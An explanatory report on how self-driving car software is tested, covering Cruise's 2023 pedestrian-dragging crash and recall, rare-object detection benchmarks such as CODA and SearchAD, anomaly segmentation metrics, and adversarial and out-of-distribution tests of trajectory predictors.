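The same disagreement came up after a Waymo robotaxi's crash with a child near a school. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop. If he is right, a test that begins when a collision is imminent starts too late, because it takes the car's speed as given.

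### Testing what a car does after a collision

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the San Francisco crash extremely rare, which was probably true of the first collision. The company later estimated that its software fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5 percent (1 − e^(−0.05)) and 39 percent (1 − e^(−0.5)), so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault.

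A developer can test what the car does after a collision without waiting for a rare crash. The software normally responded to many collisions by pulling over, and a tester can stage collisions with a dummy as often as necessary. If 300 staged collisions produced no dangerous movement, the rule of three would put the failure rate for similar collisions below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

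Collision-avoidance tests typically record whether the car hit the dummy and at what speed, so a car that stayed still after hitting the pedestrian at 18.6 mph would score the same as one that dragged her. Cruise's managers also focused on avoiding the collision. According to notes on the Quinn Emanuel report by the software engineer Dan Luu, Vogt suggested the next morning that they simulate what the robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's place. The chief operating officer expected that it would have stopped, which may be true but has no bearing on the dragging.

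The San Francisco crash suggests that tests should vary the dummy's posture (standing, crouching or lying down) and where it ends up (in front of the car, beside it or partly underneath). Testers could also change the speed and point of impact, how much of the dummy the sensors can see, and how long before contact the tracker loses it. They could deliberately mislabel a lane edge in the map and delay the connection to the remote assistants.

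Some runs should start with the car stationary, because a test that always began with a moving car would miss faults like the one Zoox reported in 2025. In May of that year, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that below 0.5 metres per second, the car could fail to detect a person lying in certain places next to it.

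For each run, testers would record the true point of contact and the one the software registered, along with the dummy's true and estimated positions. They would also record each time the car moved after its first stop, how far it went, and whether a person or the software authorised the movement. Koopman suggests that, to pass, the car must not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. Testers would also record how long it took to alert the emergency services. In San Francisco a bystander called them, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

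A car that never moved after any bump would pass all of this but block the street. Cruise was already under heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis, and Koopman thinks this criticism may have encouraged it to make its cars pull over so readily. The test should therefore include some minor collisions after which the car should pull over, and record how often it stays put unnecessarily.

Crash reports are not a dependable substitute for such tests. The September 2024 *Consent Order* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first two written reports omitted the dragging. More than 100 employees had known about it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to deceive anyone, and concluded that they had relied on a video to show the dragging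 instead of describing it, although connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Statistics compiled from those two reports would have included a car that braked and hit a pedestrian, but not the dragging.

### The recall and the evidence for the remedy

Luu's notes also record that Cruise's safety and engineering teams suggested grounding the fleet until they had a fix, and that Vogt and the chief operating officer rejected the idea. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later.

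The recall, numbered 23E-086, covered the collision-detection software in all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes about three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. It gives only one result for the remedy, which is that with the new software the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. It does not explain how Cruise established this or report testing the update on any other collisions.

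A replay of the recorded sensor data could support that one result well, because the new software only has to keep the car still. But like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, it would test only one case, which the engineers knew in advance. The filing also gives no figures for how often the updated car would stay still when it should pull over. Zoox reported a little more about its own remedy, which it checked in simulation and with real vehicles before updating 270 of them, but it also didn't give the number of tests or their results.

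NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, the same question Koopman raised about the seconds before the crash. The recall changed only what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three with injuries, and reports that the car took evasive action each time. Cruise had stopped operating by then, and the agency closed the case without deciding whether the company's cars had been cautious enough.

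## Benchmarks of rare objects and scenes: CODA and its successors

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco hit pedestrians, whom every driving detector learns to recognise. A car may also meet objects that were rare or absent in its detector's training data, such as a loose tyre or an overturned truck. A standard detector can report only the categories in its training labels, and it usually learns to treat everything else as background. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measures this weakness with 1,500 real road images containing 5,937 unusual objects.

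### Choosing 1,500 scenes from a million

CODA includes an object only if it blocked, or was about to block, a path the car could take. The object also had to fall outside six common classes, such as cars and pedestrians, or be an unusual example of one of them. More than 90 percent of the objects fall outside the six classes, including dogs, strollers and phone booths. Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up the majority.

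Most of CODA's scenes come from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. A program first removed the ground from the lidar data and grouped the remaining points into objects. It then discarded objects that a neural network classed as background, such as buildings and trees, and those that a good detector already recognised. This left a tenth of the scenes. People inspected these and kept about one in a thousand of the original million. They chose the other 443 scenes from uncommon objects already labelled in two smaller datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

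Discarding the objects that a good detector recognised makes the test harder. The highest-scoring detector found 12.8 percent of all objects in CODA but 10.2 percent of those from ONCE. Selecting objects this way is sensible for finding weak spots, but it can't show how often a detector misses unusual objects in ordinary driving.

### What the detectors missed

Li and colleagues tested six standard detectors, each trained separately on three driving datasets, and an "open-world" detector called ORE, which can label an object "unknown". They measured recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds. A detection counts only if the detector's box overlaps the human-drawn box enough, and average recall is the mean recall over required overlaps from 50 to 95 percent.

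No detector found the novel objects consistently. The detectors did not have to name the objects correctly, because Li and colleagues considered noticing an obstacle more important than classifying it. The score of 12.8 percent came from RetinaNet, a standard detector that reached 40.4 percent on ordinary images from its own training dataset. ORE found 8.3 percent of all the objects and labelled only 3.4 percent of the novel ones as unknown.

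The low scores partly reflect badly fitting boxes. RetinaNet's recall was 23.2 percent with a required overlap of 50 percent. In the KITTI scenes, lowering the requirement from 50 to 30 percent raised another detector's recall for large objects from 8.3 to 28.8 percent. A loose box may be good enough for braking, although at 30 percent some matches may be detections of something nearby.

The detectors also used only camera images. The selection program, which uses lidar as well, found 63.9 percent of the same large objects at 30 percent overlap, and it was not used to choose the KITTI scenes. Lidar can detect an object in the road without identifying it, so a car with lidar may do much better than CODA's main results suggest.

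Recall does not penalise false detections, which could make a car brake needlessly. Li and colleagues chose it because they had labelled only unusual objects in the car's way, so a measure of precision would have penalised detectors for correctly finding ordinary cars. But a detector can raise its recall by drawing more boxes. One version of RetinaNet drew 86 boxes per image on average and scored 11.9 percent, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and scored 8.3 percent. When each could draw only ten, they scored 5.4 and 5.5 percent.

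### From anomaly score to alarm

Benchmarks of anomaly segmentation do count false alarms. In this task, a model gives every pixel an anomaly score, and a threshold decides which pixels to flag. One of the simplest scores uses the probabilities that an ordinary segmentation network assigns to its known classes:

anomaly score = 1 − (probability of the most likely class)

If the network assigns a pixel a 97 percent probability of being road, the score is 0.03. For a pixel on a fallen sofa, it might assign 40 percent to road, 35 percent to car and 25 percent to wall, so the score is 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the sofa pixel, while 0.02 flags both.

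Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies and raises more false alarms. Three ratios describe the trade-off:

Recall = flagged anomalous pixels / all anomalous pixels

Precision = flagged anomalous pixels / all flagged pixels

False positive rate = flagged normal pixels / all normal pixels

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR, usually reported as average precision, or AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 100 percent, and a model that ranks pixels at random scores roughly the percentage of pixels that are anomalous. The false positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that the model flags as anomalous when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95 percent of the anomalous ones.

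Suppose a fallen box covers 2,000 of an image's 2 million pixels. A model with an FPR95 of 1 percent flags 1,900 of the box's pixels and 19,980 normal ones, so its precision is below 9 percent.

The number of alarms in an hour of driving depends on how these pixels clump together, so it is easier to calculate from a detector that scores whole images. Schmidt and colleagues built one to recognise conditions unlike those in Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary street scenes. Its FPR95 was only 0.33 percent when the unfamiliar images showed fog, rain, snow or night. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the detector would raise this many false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving:

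36,000 × 0.0033 ≈ 119

That is one false alarm every 30 seconds. If the car waited for three flagged images in a row and the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 36,000 × 0.0033³ per hour, or about one in 770 hours. But successive images are nearly identical, so an error in one will probably recur in the next. The real rate lies somewhere between these two figures, and a benchmark of separate images can't measure it.

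### Current scores

Two benchmarks dominate this work. *Fishyscapes* (2019) combines Cityscapes images that have objects pasted into them with real images of small road hazards from an older dataset, Lost & Found. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) now has one track for unusual objects in general and another for obstacles on the road. A review by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), focuses on road obstacles as the practical application.

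Scores have risen a long way. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these results for the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, in percent:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017), the simple score above | 40.34 | 10.36 | 90.82 |
| PEBAL (2022) | 58.81 | 4.76 | 98.96 |
| RPL (2023) | 70.61 | 2.52 | 99.39 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 93.12 | 0.06 | 99.42 |

AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random normal one. The last two methods have nearly the same AUROC, although their average precision differs by more than 22 points. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) describes the same problem in industrial inspection, where anomalies are also rare and AUROC can be high despite many false positives.

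Even 0.06 percent of a 2-megapixel image is 1,200 pixels, or a patch about 35 pixels square, which is the size of a small, distant obstacle in the image. The same average could come from one such patch in every image or from very large patches in a few images.

*SAFe* (2026) reports the best results so far on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track. On the general track, it has the highest average precision among methods built on foundation models (large networks trained on broad collections of data). *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AUPR of 92.83 percent and an FPR95 of 2.89 percent on the general track, without retraining the underlying network. The strongest method in its comparison, RPL+CoroCL, was trained on examples of outliers.

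The objects covered by that training are no longer corner cases by Schmidt and colleagues' definition. A foundation model has probably also seen plenty of cows and sofas, though perhaps not on a road. Such training is a good way to build a safer car, but a high score is then weaker evidence of how the car would handle something truly new.

Pixel scores can also hide missed objects. If an elephant covers 95,000 pixels and five small boxes cover 1,000 each, a model that flags only the elephant has 95 percent pixel recall but misses five of the six objects. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects. One such score, F1*, combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1* of 70.1 percent for road obstacles but only 48.7 percent on the general track.

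### Obstacles in fog

Schmidt and colleagues tested what happens when an unusual object and unfamiliar weather coincide. They added computer-generated fog to Lost & Found at three densities and ran two segmentation networks, U3HS and P2F. A separate detector judged whether each image as a whole was unlike the clear-weather training data. The table gives the results in percent:

| Fog density | U3HS: AP | U3HS: FPR95 | P2F: AP | P2F: FPR95 | Fog detector: FPR95 |
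|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 26.1 | 66.6 | 16.8 | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 67.6 | 16.0 | 92.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.6 | 43.8 | 68.2 | 15.3 | 84.6 |
| 0.02 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 47.8 |

P2F handled the fog well, and its average precision rose slightly. U3HS raised far more false alarms. The fog detector was almost useless in the lightest fog, because when set to catch 95 percent of the foggy images, it also flagged 92.3 percent of the clear ones.

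Schmidt and colleagues reply that light fog changes the image little, so it is hard to detect but also does little harm. Their tests on Cityscapes support this. As the fog thickened, the networks labelled ordinary pixels less accurately and the fog detector's FPR95 fell from 84.25 to 6.96 percent. The Lost & Found results support it less well, because the false positive rate of U3HS rose most in the lightest fog, where the fog detector was least able to give a warning.

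### Who chooses the objects, and how common they are

People chose the unusual objects in all these tests. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) argue that rare objects appear much more often in datasets like CODA than in ordinary driving, and that the selection may leave out the ones that are hardest to find. Their annotators instead spent eight months searching all 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets for 90 rare classes, such as people on crutches, horse-drawn carriages and cars with an open hood. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

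SearchAD tests whether a model can find these images. Given a short description or five example pictures, the model ranks all the test images by how well they match. The main score averages the precision at the rank of each relevant image. For example, if the only two relevant images come first and tenth, the score is (1/1 + 2/10)/2, or 60 percent. The best model averaged 14.27 percent over the 90 classes using descriptions, and 8.31 percent using pictures. In a search for fog, it mistakenly returned images with a dirty windscreen.

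A score of 14 percent measures how well a developer could search recorded driving for examples to train on. It does not mean that a car would miss 86 percent of rare objects. Search still matters because a company that wants to fix rare failures by collecting more data has to find that data first.

Labelling every image keeps the natural proportions within the eleven datasets, but those datasets are not a random sample of driving. Li and colleagues describe the scenes in one of them, Lost & Found, as artificial. Another, a collection of traffic-sign images, supplies 76 percent of the training images that show caravan trailers. Embacher and colleagues say they chose the 90 classes for their effect on driving, the danger involved and legal requirements. These criteria are reasonable, but a list chosen by people can't include a hazard that nobody thought of.

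None of these scores weights a miss by how often the object appears per mile or how much harm hitting it would do. SearchAD weights all classes equally, so a Segway counts as much as a person on crutches. CODA instead weights all objects equally, so a detector could improve its score by finding more traffic cones without finding any more dogs. Some of CODA's classes also have only a few examples, and a detector that found all ten dogs in a test could still miss about one in four dogs in general.

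### When a miss changes the driving

A car can fail to detect an object for several seconds without harm if it still has room to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses stopping distance to assess detection. The study, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulates a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. On a dry road, the car needs 25.55 metres to react and stop. To pass, five general-purpose image detectors must reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car is that close to the sign, and stay above 0.75 from then on.

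The first set of tests used three levels each of cloud, rain and fog, three heights and three directions of the sun, and four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 combinations (3⁵ × 4). Many of these caused no trouble. Of the weather and lighting conditions, fog and low sun did the most harm. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather, confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres from the sign. The car covers that distance in one second, so with a one-second reaction time it would reach the sign just as it began to brake. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 and then reached 0.75 at about 12.5 metres.

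The study used the dry-road distance even for simulated rain. Its formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, so the detectors would need to recognise the sign from about twice as far away. Some combinations that passed in the rain might therefore not have been safe.

A robotaxi might do better than these five detectors, which used only camera images and were trained on general photographs. Its map would also normally show the sign. Vassilev and colleagues reply that maps go out of date, and that stop signs at roadworks and on school buses appear without warning.

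Small average losses in accuracy can also have serious effects. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested lane detectors on shadows, reflections and tyre marks that resemble lane markings. Accuracy fell by 5.27 percent on average, and by 7.20 percent for shadows. In simulator tests of two complete driving systems, such illusions caused wrong decisions that led to crashes.

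### Waymo's long-tail scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Waymo's dataset for systems that turn camera images directly into a driving path, and scores them on that path. The dataset contains 4,021 20-second driving segments, with views from eight cameras. The scenes include debris, complicated roadworks and cyclists losing control. Unlike CODA's single images, these segments can show unusual movements as well as unusual objects.

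The researchers define rarity by distance driven. In a sample of 6,391,012 miles, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. This figure combines all kinds of scenes and depends on how broadly the rules define them, so it doesn't measure how often a particular event occurs, such as a cyclist falling in front of the car. The rules also rely on automatic detection and tracking, so they may overlook scenes in which the software missed the important object. Manual selection and searches with Google's Gemini model add some scenes that the rules don't cover.

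Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset scored higher than the others throughout. But the instructions to Gemini combined rarity with complexity and risk, so a common but difficult scene could also get a high score.

To score the driving, trained raters first found the moment when the car had to make a decision. They then chose three paths, at least one of them good, from a small set of computer-generated paths for the next five seconds. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more for combined faults.

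A model's path earns points by staying close to a rated path. At 11 metres per second or more, "close" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. If d is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit, then:

score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Suppose that after three seconds a model's path is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, but after five seconds it is within the limits. It scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2 at three seconds and 10 at five seconds, for an average of 6.6. At each time, the highest score from the three rated paths counts, and the final score can't fall below 4.

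Xu and colleagues argue that this is fairer than ADE, which accepts only one path even when several are sensible. Measures based on predicted collisions require the position of every obstacle, which is hard to label for something like a flock of birds. Among 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, those with a lower ADE often did not get better ratings.

The rating has weaknesses. A path with one safety violation keeps 8 points unless the rater deducts more, although the paper treats 6 as the minimum for a safe path. Scores also cannot fall below 4, which limits how much the worst failures lower the average. Poutine, the best system in the paper, averaged 7.986. A model that drove perfectly in two thirds of the scenes and got the minimum score in the rest would average 8.0, so a team choosing between systems would need the scores for individual scenes.

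To check the measure, Xu and colleagues added three things they expected to help a simple model: training on rare scenes, more cameras and repeated sampling. Its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. A stronger check would test whether models with higher scores also have fewer collisions when driving in a simulator.

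## Tests of trajectory predictors with altered and unfamiliar movements

A forecast can be wrong even when perception has found and labelled everyone correctly, because an ordinary-looking cyclist may move unexpectedly. Researchers test predictors for this weakness in two ways. They alter a recorded movement or the road until the forecast fails, or they use unaltered recordings of places or road users unlike those in the training data.

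### Searching for the worst movement

A predictor f turns a road user's past positions X into a forecast, which the tester compares with the recorded future Y. An adversarial search looks for the small change δ to the past that does the most damage:

maximise ADE(f(X + δ), Y), with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ d at every past step t, and within limits on speed and acceleration

The search starts from the recorded movement. In each round, a program calculates how slightly shifting each past position would change the prediction error, then shifts all the positions in the directions that increase the error. If the new path breaks a limit, the program pulls it back within the limit before the next round. A tester who can't see inside the network can instead try many changes and build on the ones that increase the error most. Either search can prove that a bad case exists, but finding none doesn't prove there are none,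 because the search may have missed a worse path than any it found.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) published the first study of this kind to account for what a real vehicle can do, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested three predictors on three datasets, with 100 scenes from each. They shifted past positions by up to 1 metre, which keeps a car in its lane if it starts in the middle. ADE rose by 167 percent on average and FDE by 150 percent. In 62.2 percent of cases, the average deviation in the targeted direction was more than half a lane's width.

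Those figures describe a single forecast, but a self-driving car keeps making new ones. When the search had to keep the forecasts wrong for three seconds, the average sideways error on one dataset fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres. Errors that last this long can still cause hard braking. In one three-second case, another car drove straight ahead beside the self-driving car. Altering its past positions by at most half a metre raised the average leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres and made the forecast look like a lane change. The planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would have made the self-driving car brake at 12 m/s², harder than the Volvo in Tempe could brake.

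Trajectron++ had the lowest error on unaltered data in all three datasets, but a simpler model called FQA did better under attack on two of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two positions, which makes changes to earlier positions ineffective.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that this method's limits were too loose because Zhang's team had derived them from the spread of values in each dataset, where noisy position data can imply impossible driving. The highest acceleration in nuScenes, for example, is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. *AdvDO* therefore alters a vehicle's acceleration and steering, then calculates the resulting positions with a simple vehicle model.

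On 150 nuScenes scenes, this raised the ADE of the AgentFormer predictor from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. The earlier search raised it to 2.34 metres, but a tenth of its paths broke the limit on how sharply a car can turn. After Cao and colleagues corrected the search's limits, it raised the ADE to only 1.88 metres. With only the corrected search, AgentFormer would have seemed robust because the search was weak.

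### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, altered the road instead. Their program keeps the road as recorded up to 5 metres ahead of the vehicle and adds a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples beyond that point. It then searches for the shape that puts the most forecast points off the road. To keep the scene drivable, the program slows the vehicle's recorded approach if it exceeds the highest speed the bend allows:

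v_max = √(μgR)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the radius of the tightest part of the bend. With their value of 0.7 for μ, a vehicle can take a bend with a radius of 20 metres at up to 11.7 metres per second.

On the original roads, at most 2 percent of the forecasts from each of three leading predictors left the road. On the altered roads, 63, 66 and 82 percent did. A simple rule that follows the middle of the lane stayed on the road every time, which is good evidence that the bends were drivable. Bahari's team also searched map data from places including New York and Paris for similar roads, and found real locations where a predictor failed in the same way.

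A forecast that leaves the road is a clearer failure than one with a large ADE, because the tester doesn't need to know where the vehicle would have gone. This failure is also fairly easy to fix. Further training on the altered scenes cut the share of forecasts that left the road by about 30 percent. *Stay on Track* (2023) reports a cut of more than 90 percent from describing each position by its distance along the lane and its offset from the centre line, which gives the predictor similar inputs for a bend and a straight road.

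### Could the road user still follow the recorded future?

When a tester alters a road user's past movement, average displacement error (ADE) still measures the new forecast against the original future path. This is a fair test only if the road user could still have followed that path after the altered movement.

Suppose a recorded car slows to 6 metres per second and turns left with a radius of 8 metres. By the formula above, the maximum speed for that turn is 7.4 metres per second. The search makes the car accelerate at 5 m/s² for the last 0.6 seconds before the turn, which moves it only 0.9 metres from its recorded position but raises its speed to 9 metres per second. A forecast that the car will miss the turn is then correct, but the test counts the forecast's distance from the recorded turn as error. *Stay on Track* makes the similar point that when a car swerves within its lane, a forecast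 that it will enter the opposite lane could well be reasonable.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, tried to measure how much this matters. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, and tested Trajectron++ on forecasts of 1.2 seconds. Their method alters the future along with the past. Both have to be drivable, and the altered future has to stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded path, so the driver still completes the turn. The table compares it with looser methods that had the same 0.9-metre limit on changes to the past:

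| What the search altered | ADE (m) | Average acceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Past positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, within the dataset's range (Zhang's method) | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Past and future acceleration and steering | 0.250 | 0.9 |

The two methods that move positions directly require accelerations of about five times gravity. The positions are a tenth of a second apart, so moving one of them forward by 10 centimetres raises the car's speed by 1 metre per second just before that point and lowers it by the same amount just after. The car would need to brake at 20 m/s² in between. Part of the gap between Zhang's method and the others may come from this dataset, which includes several collisions and so has an unusually wide range of accelerations.

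The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in error, from 1.030 to 0.250 metres, came from removing artefacts and how much came from a weaker attack. The last method made smaller changes to the past, with the largest averaging 0.15 metres instead of 0.84, and that alone would have lowered the error.

*AdvDO* includes a cleaner comparison, in which Cao's team kept the car's state at the moment of the forecast exactly as recorded, so the car could still follow its recorded future. AgentFormer's ADE then rose from 1.83 to 2.23 metres, rather than to 3.39 metres. The predictor was still vulnerable, but much less so than in the main result.

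However, strictly limited changes can still cause large errors. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied the same kind of drivable change to real recordings from German roundabouts. With a limit of only 0.25 metres, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 to 4.989 metres. The ADE of a second predictor, ADAPT, which was much less accurate on the unaltered recordings, rose from 0.537 to 0.655 metres.

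The critics are right that the early percentages mix real weaknesses with artefacts. It is also unclear how often anyone would drive like this by accident. Zhang's team argue that the altered movements could occur naturally, because some normal drivers also change speed erratically. Their detector caught 88 percent of altered paths but also flagged 27 percent of normal ones. That overlap makes it plausible that similar movements occur in traffic, but it doesn't show how often. *DTP-Attack* (2026) adds that limits set by hand fail to capture the complexity of real vehicle dynamics.

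### Real movements from somewhere else

Recordings from an unfamiliar place avoid this dispute because somebody really drove that way. The *Shifts* (2021) dataset was an early attempt to standardise such tests. Its vehicle recordings come from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States, and it sets aside scenes whose location or type of precipitation differs from the training data. This tests how predictors handle new surroundings, but not necessarily unusual movements, because people on a snowy street in a new city may still drive normally.

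In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted several public datasets to one format so that they could train a predictor on one and test it on another. Their score was the final error, in metres, of the best of six forecast paths, plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the model gave that path. The penalty can't exceed 1, so distance usually makes up most of the score. MTR, a large predictor, scored 2.13 on Waymo's data after training on Waymo's data. It scored 4.68 after training on Argoverse 2, another American dataset, and 7.38 after training on nuScenes.

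Different datasets also have different sensors and labelling, which could account for part of the gap. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three cities from a single dataset, using 10,000 samples from each and a smaller predictor, AutoBot:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
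| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, did badly in Pittsburgh, where they drive on the right. The Boston model did almost as badly in Pittsburgh, even though people drive on the right in both cities. The Pittsburgh model had little trouble in Boston, so the performance gap in one direction is a poor guide to the gap in the other.

More varied training data reduced error considerably, except on the hardest movements. When MTR trained on all three datasets together, its error fell from 2.86 to 2.27 on nuScenes and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right-hand U-turns. Feng's team also grouped movements by how far they departed from a simple extrapolation of the past. Error fell from 4.52 to 2.97 in the middle group but only from 4.25 to 4.20 in the hardest group.

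Training on more data is a less certain remedy. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained predictors on Waymo's data, which has more than twice as many scenes as Argoverse 2, and tested them on Argoverse 2. They expected errors to rise less than when training on Argoverse 2 and testing on Waymo. But their own small model's ADE rose by 0.643 metres, or 78 percent, whereas it fell slightly in the reverse test.

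Feng's team had found that models trained on Waymo's data performed best on other datasets. The results may differ because the two studies prepared the data differently. To match Argoverse 2, Yao and colleagues gave the predictors 5 seconds of each Waymo movement as history instead of 1.1. They suspect that this moved many of the difficult manoeuvres into the history, which made the training task easier. They also mention the noisier recordings in Argoverse 2 as a possible explanation. They haven't tested either explanation in a controlled experiment.

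The ranking of predictors can change too. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared two established predictors with models that represent paths as smooth curves. The established predictors did better on familiar data, but the smooth-curve models had lower errors in several tests on unfamiliar data. A company that chose its predictor from a public leaderboard could therefore pick the wrong one for a new city.

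Most of this evidence concerns cars. Feng's team used only vehicles, and Yao's main results give a single error for all the road users chosen as targets. In *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam and Gangisetty (2025) studied pedestrians on Indian roads, where many crossings have no signals. Methods for predicting whether a person would cross did up to 15 percent worse there than on standard datasets. None of these studies gives a separate error for cyclists, and their results can't be used to estimate one, because a bicycle can turn more tightly than a car and switch between road and sidewalk, and its rider may ignore the direction of the lane.

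### Scoring how unusual a movement is

The extrapolation score in *UniTraj* is called Kalman difficulty, after the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. It is the final displacement error of the filter's forecast, which doesn't take the map or other road users into account. Abrupt movements, such as a sudden U-turn, score high. But a cyclist who rides steadily against traffic scores close to zero, because extrapolation is accurate for someone who keeps going straight. A predictor that relies on the lane's direction could still misplace that cyclist by 30 metres after three seconds, as in the example at the start. Kalman difficulty therefore doesn't identify steady movements that are unusual only in relation to the road.

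Another approach measures surprise using the predictor's own probabilities. If the predictor gave probability p to the movement that happened, the movement's surprise is −ln p. A manoeuvre with a 90 percent probability has a surprise of 0.1, and one with a 1 percent probability has a surprise of 4.6.

Positions are continuous, so a model gives them a probability density. A vague forecast has a low density everywhere, and even its most likely outcome then looks surprising. Researchers at Waymo have proposed subtracting the surprise of the most likely outcome, so that this outcome always scores zero. For a forecast with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ, a road user who ends up a distance d from the expected position then has a surprise of:

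ln p_max − ln p = d² / (2σ²)

If a cyclist swerves 1.5 metres, the surprise is 4.5 when σ is 0.5 metres and 0.5 when σ is 1.5 metres, so the score depends as much on the model's confidence as on the cyclist. A predictor that has a large σ for all cyclists would give low scores to almost everything they do. If testers collect the movements with the highest scores from one predictor, the collection will be harder for that predictor than for others, much as CODA was harder for detectors like the one that helped to select its scenes.

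A model's misplaced confidence is more dangerous before the outcome is known. A model trained only on cyclists who ride with the traffic may give a narrow forecast (a small σ) in the wrong direction. The surprise will be enormous a second later, but at the time of the forecast the planner has only the small σ, which normally means that it can drive close to the cyclist. Comparing the last second's forecasts with what happened would give some warning. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) develops a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and tests it on the Shifts data and on artificially unusual movements. It scores the detector by AUROC, which can hide false alarms.

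### Errors that change what the car does

Displacement error does not depend on where the self-driving car is. Suppose two cyclists are near the car's path. The first is on a separate track across the road. The model predicts that she will keep riding, but she stops, and the final error is 12 metres. The second is just ahead, riding a metre to the right of the space the car will pass through. The model predicts that he will go straight, but he moves 1.2 metres left to avoid a pothole. This puts him in front of the car, yet the error is only a tenth as large.

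Planning-aware metrics weight each forecast error by how much the forecast affects the car's plan. A planner gives every possible plan a cost, which rises if the plan brings the car close to a road user. The weight comes from the derivative of that cost with respect to the road user's forecast position, so an error counts heavily if moving the forecast slightly would change the cost a lot.

Say the first cyclist has a weight of 0.02 and the second 0.98 (invented figures). The table shows what a team would gain by correcting either forecast:

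| | Plain average error (m) | Weighted error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts wrong | 6.60 | 1.42 |
| First cyclist's forecast corrected | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Second cyclist's forecast corrected | 6.00 | 0.24 |

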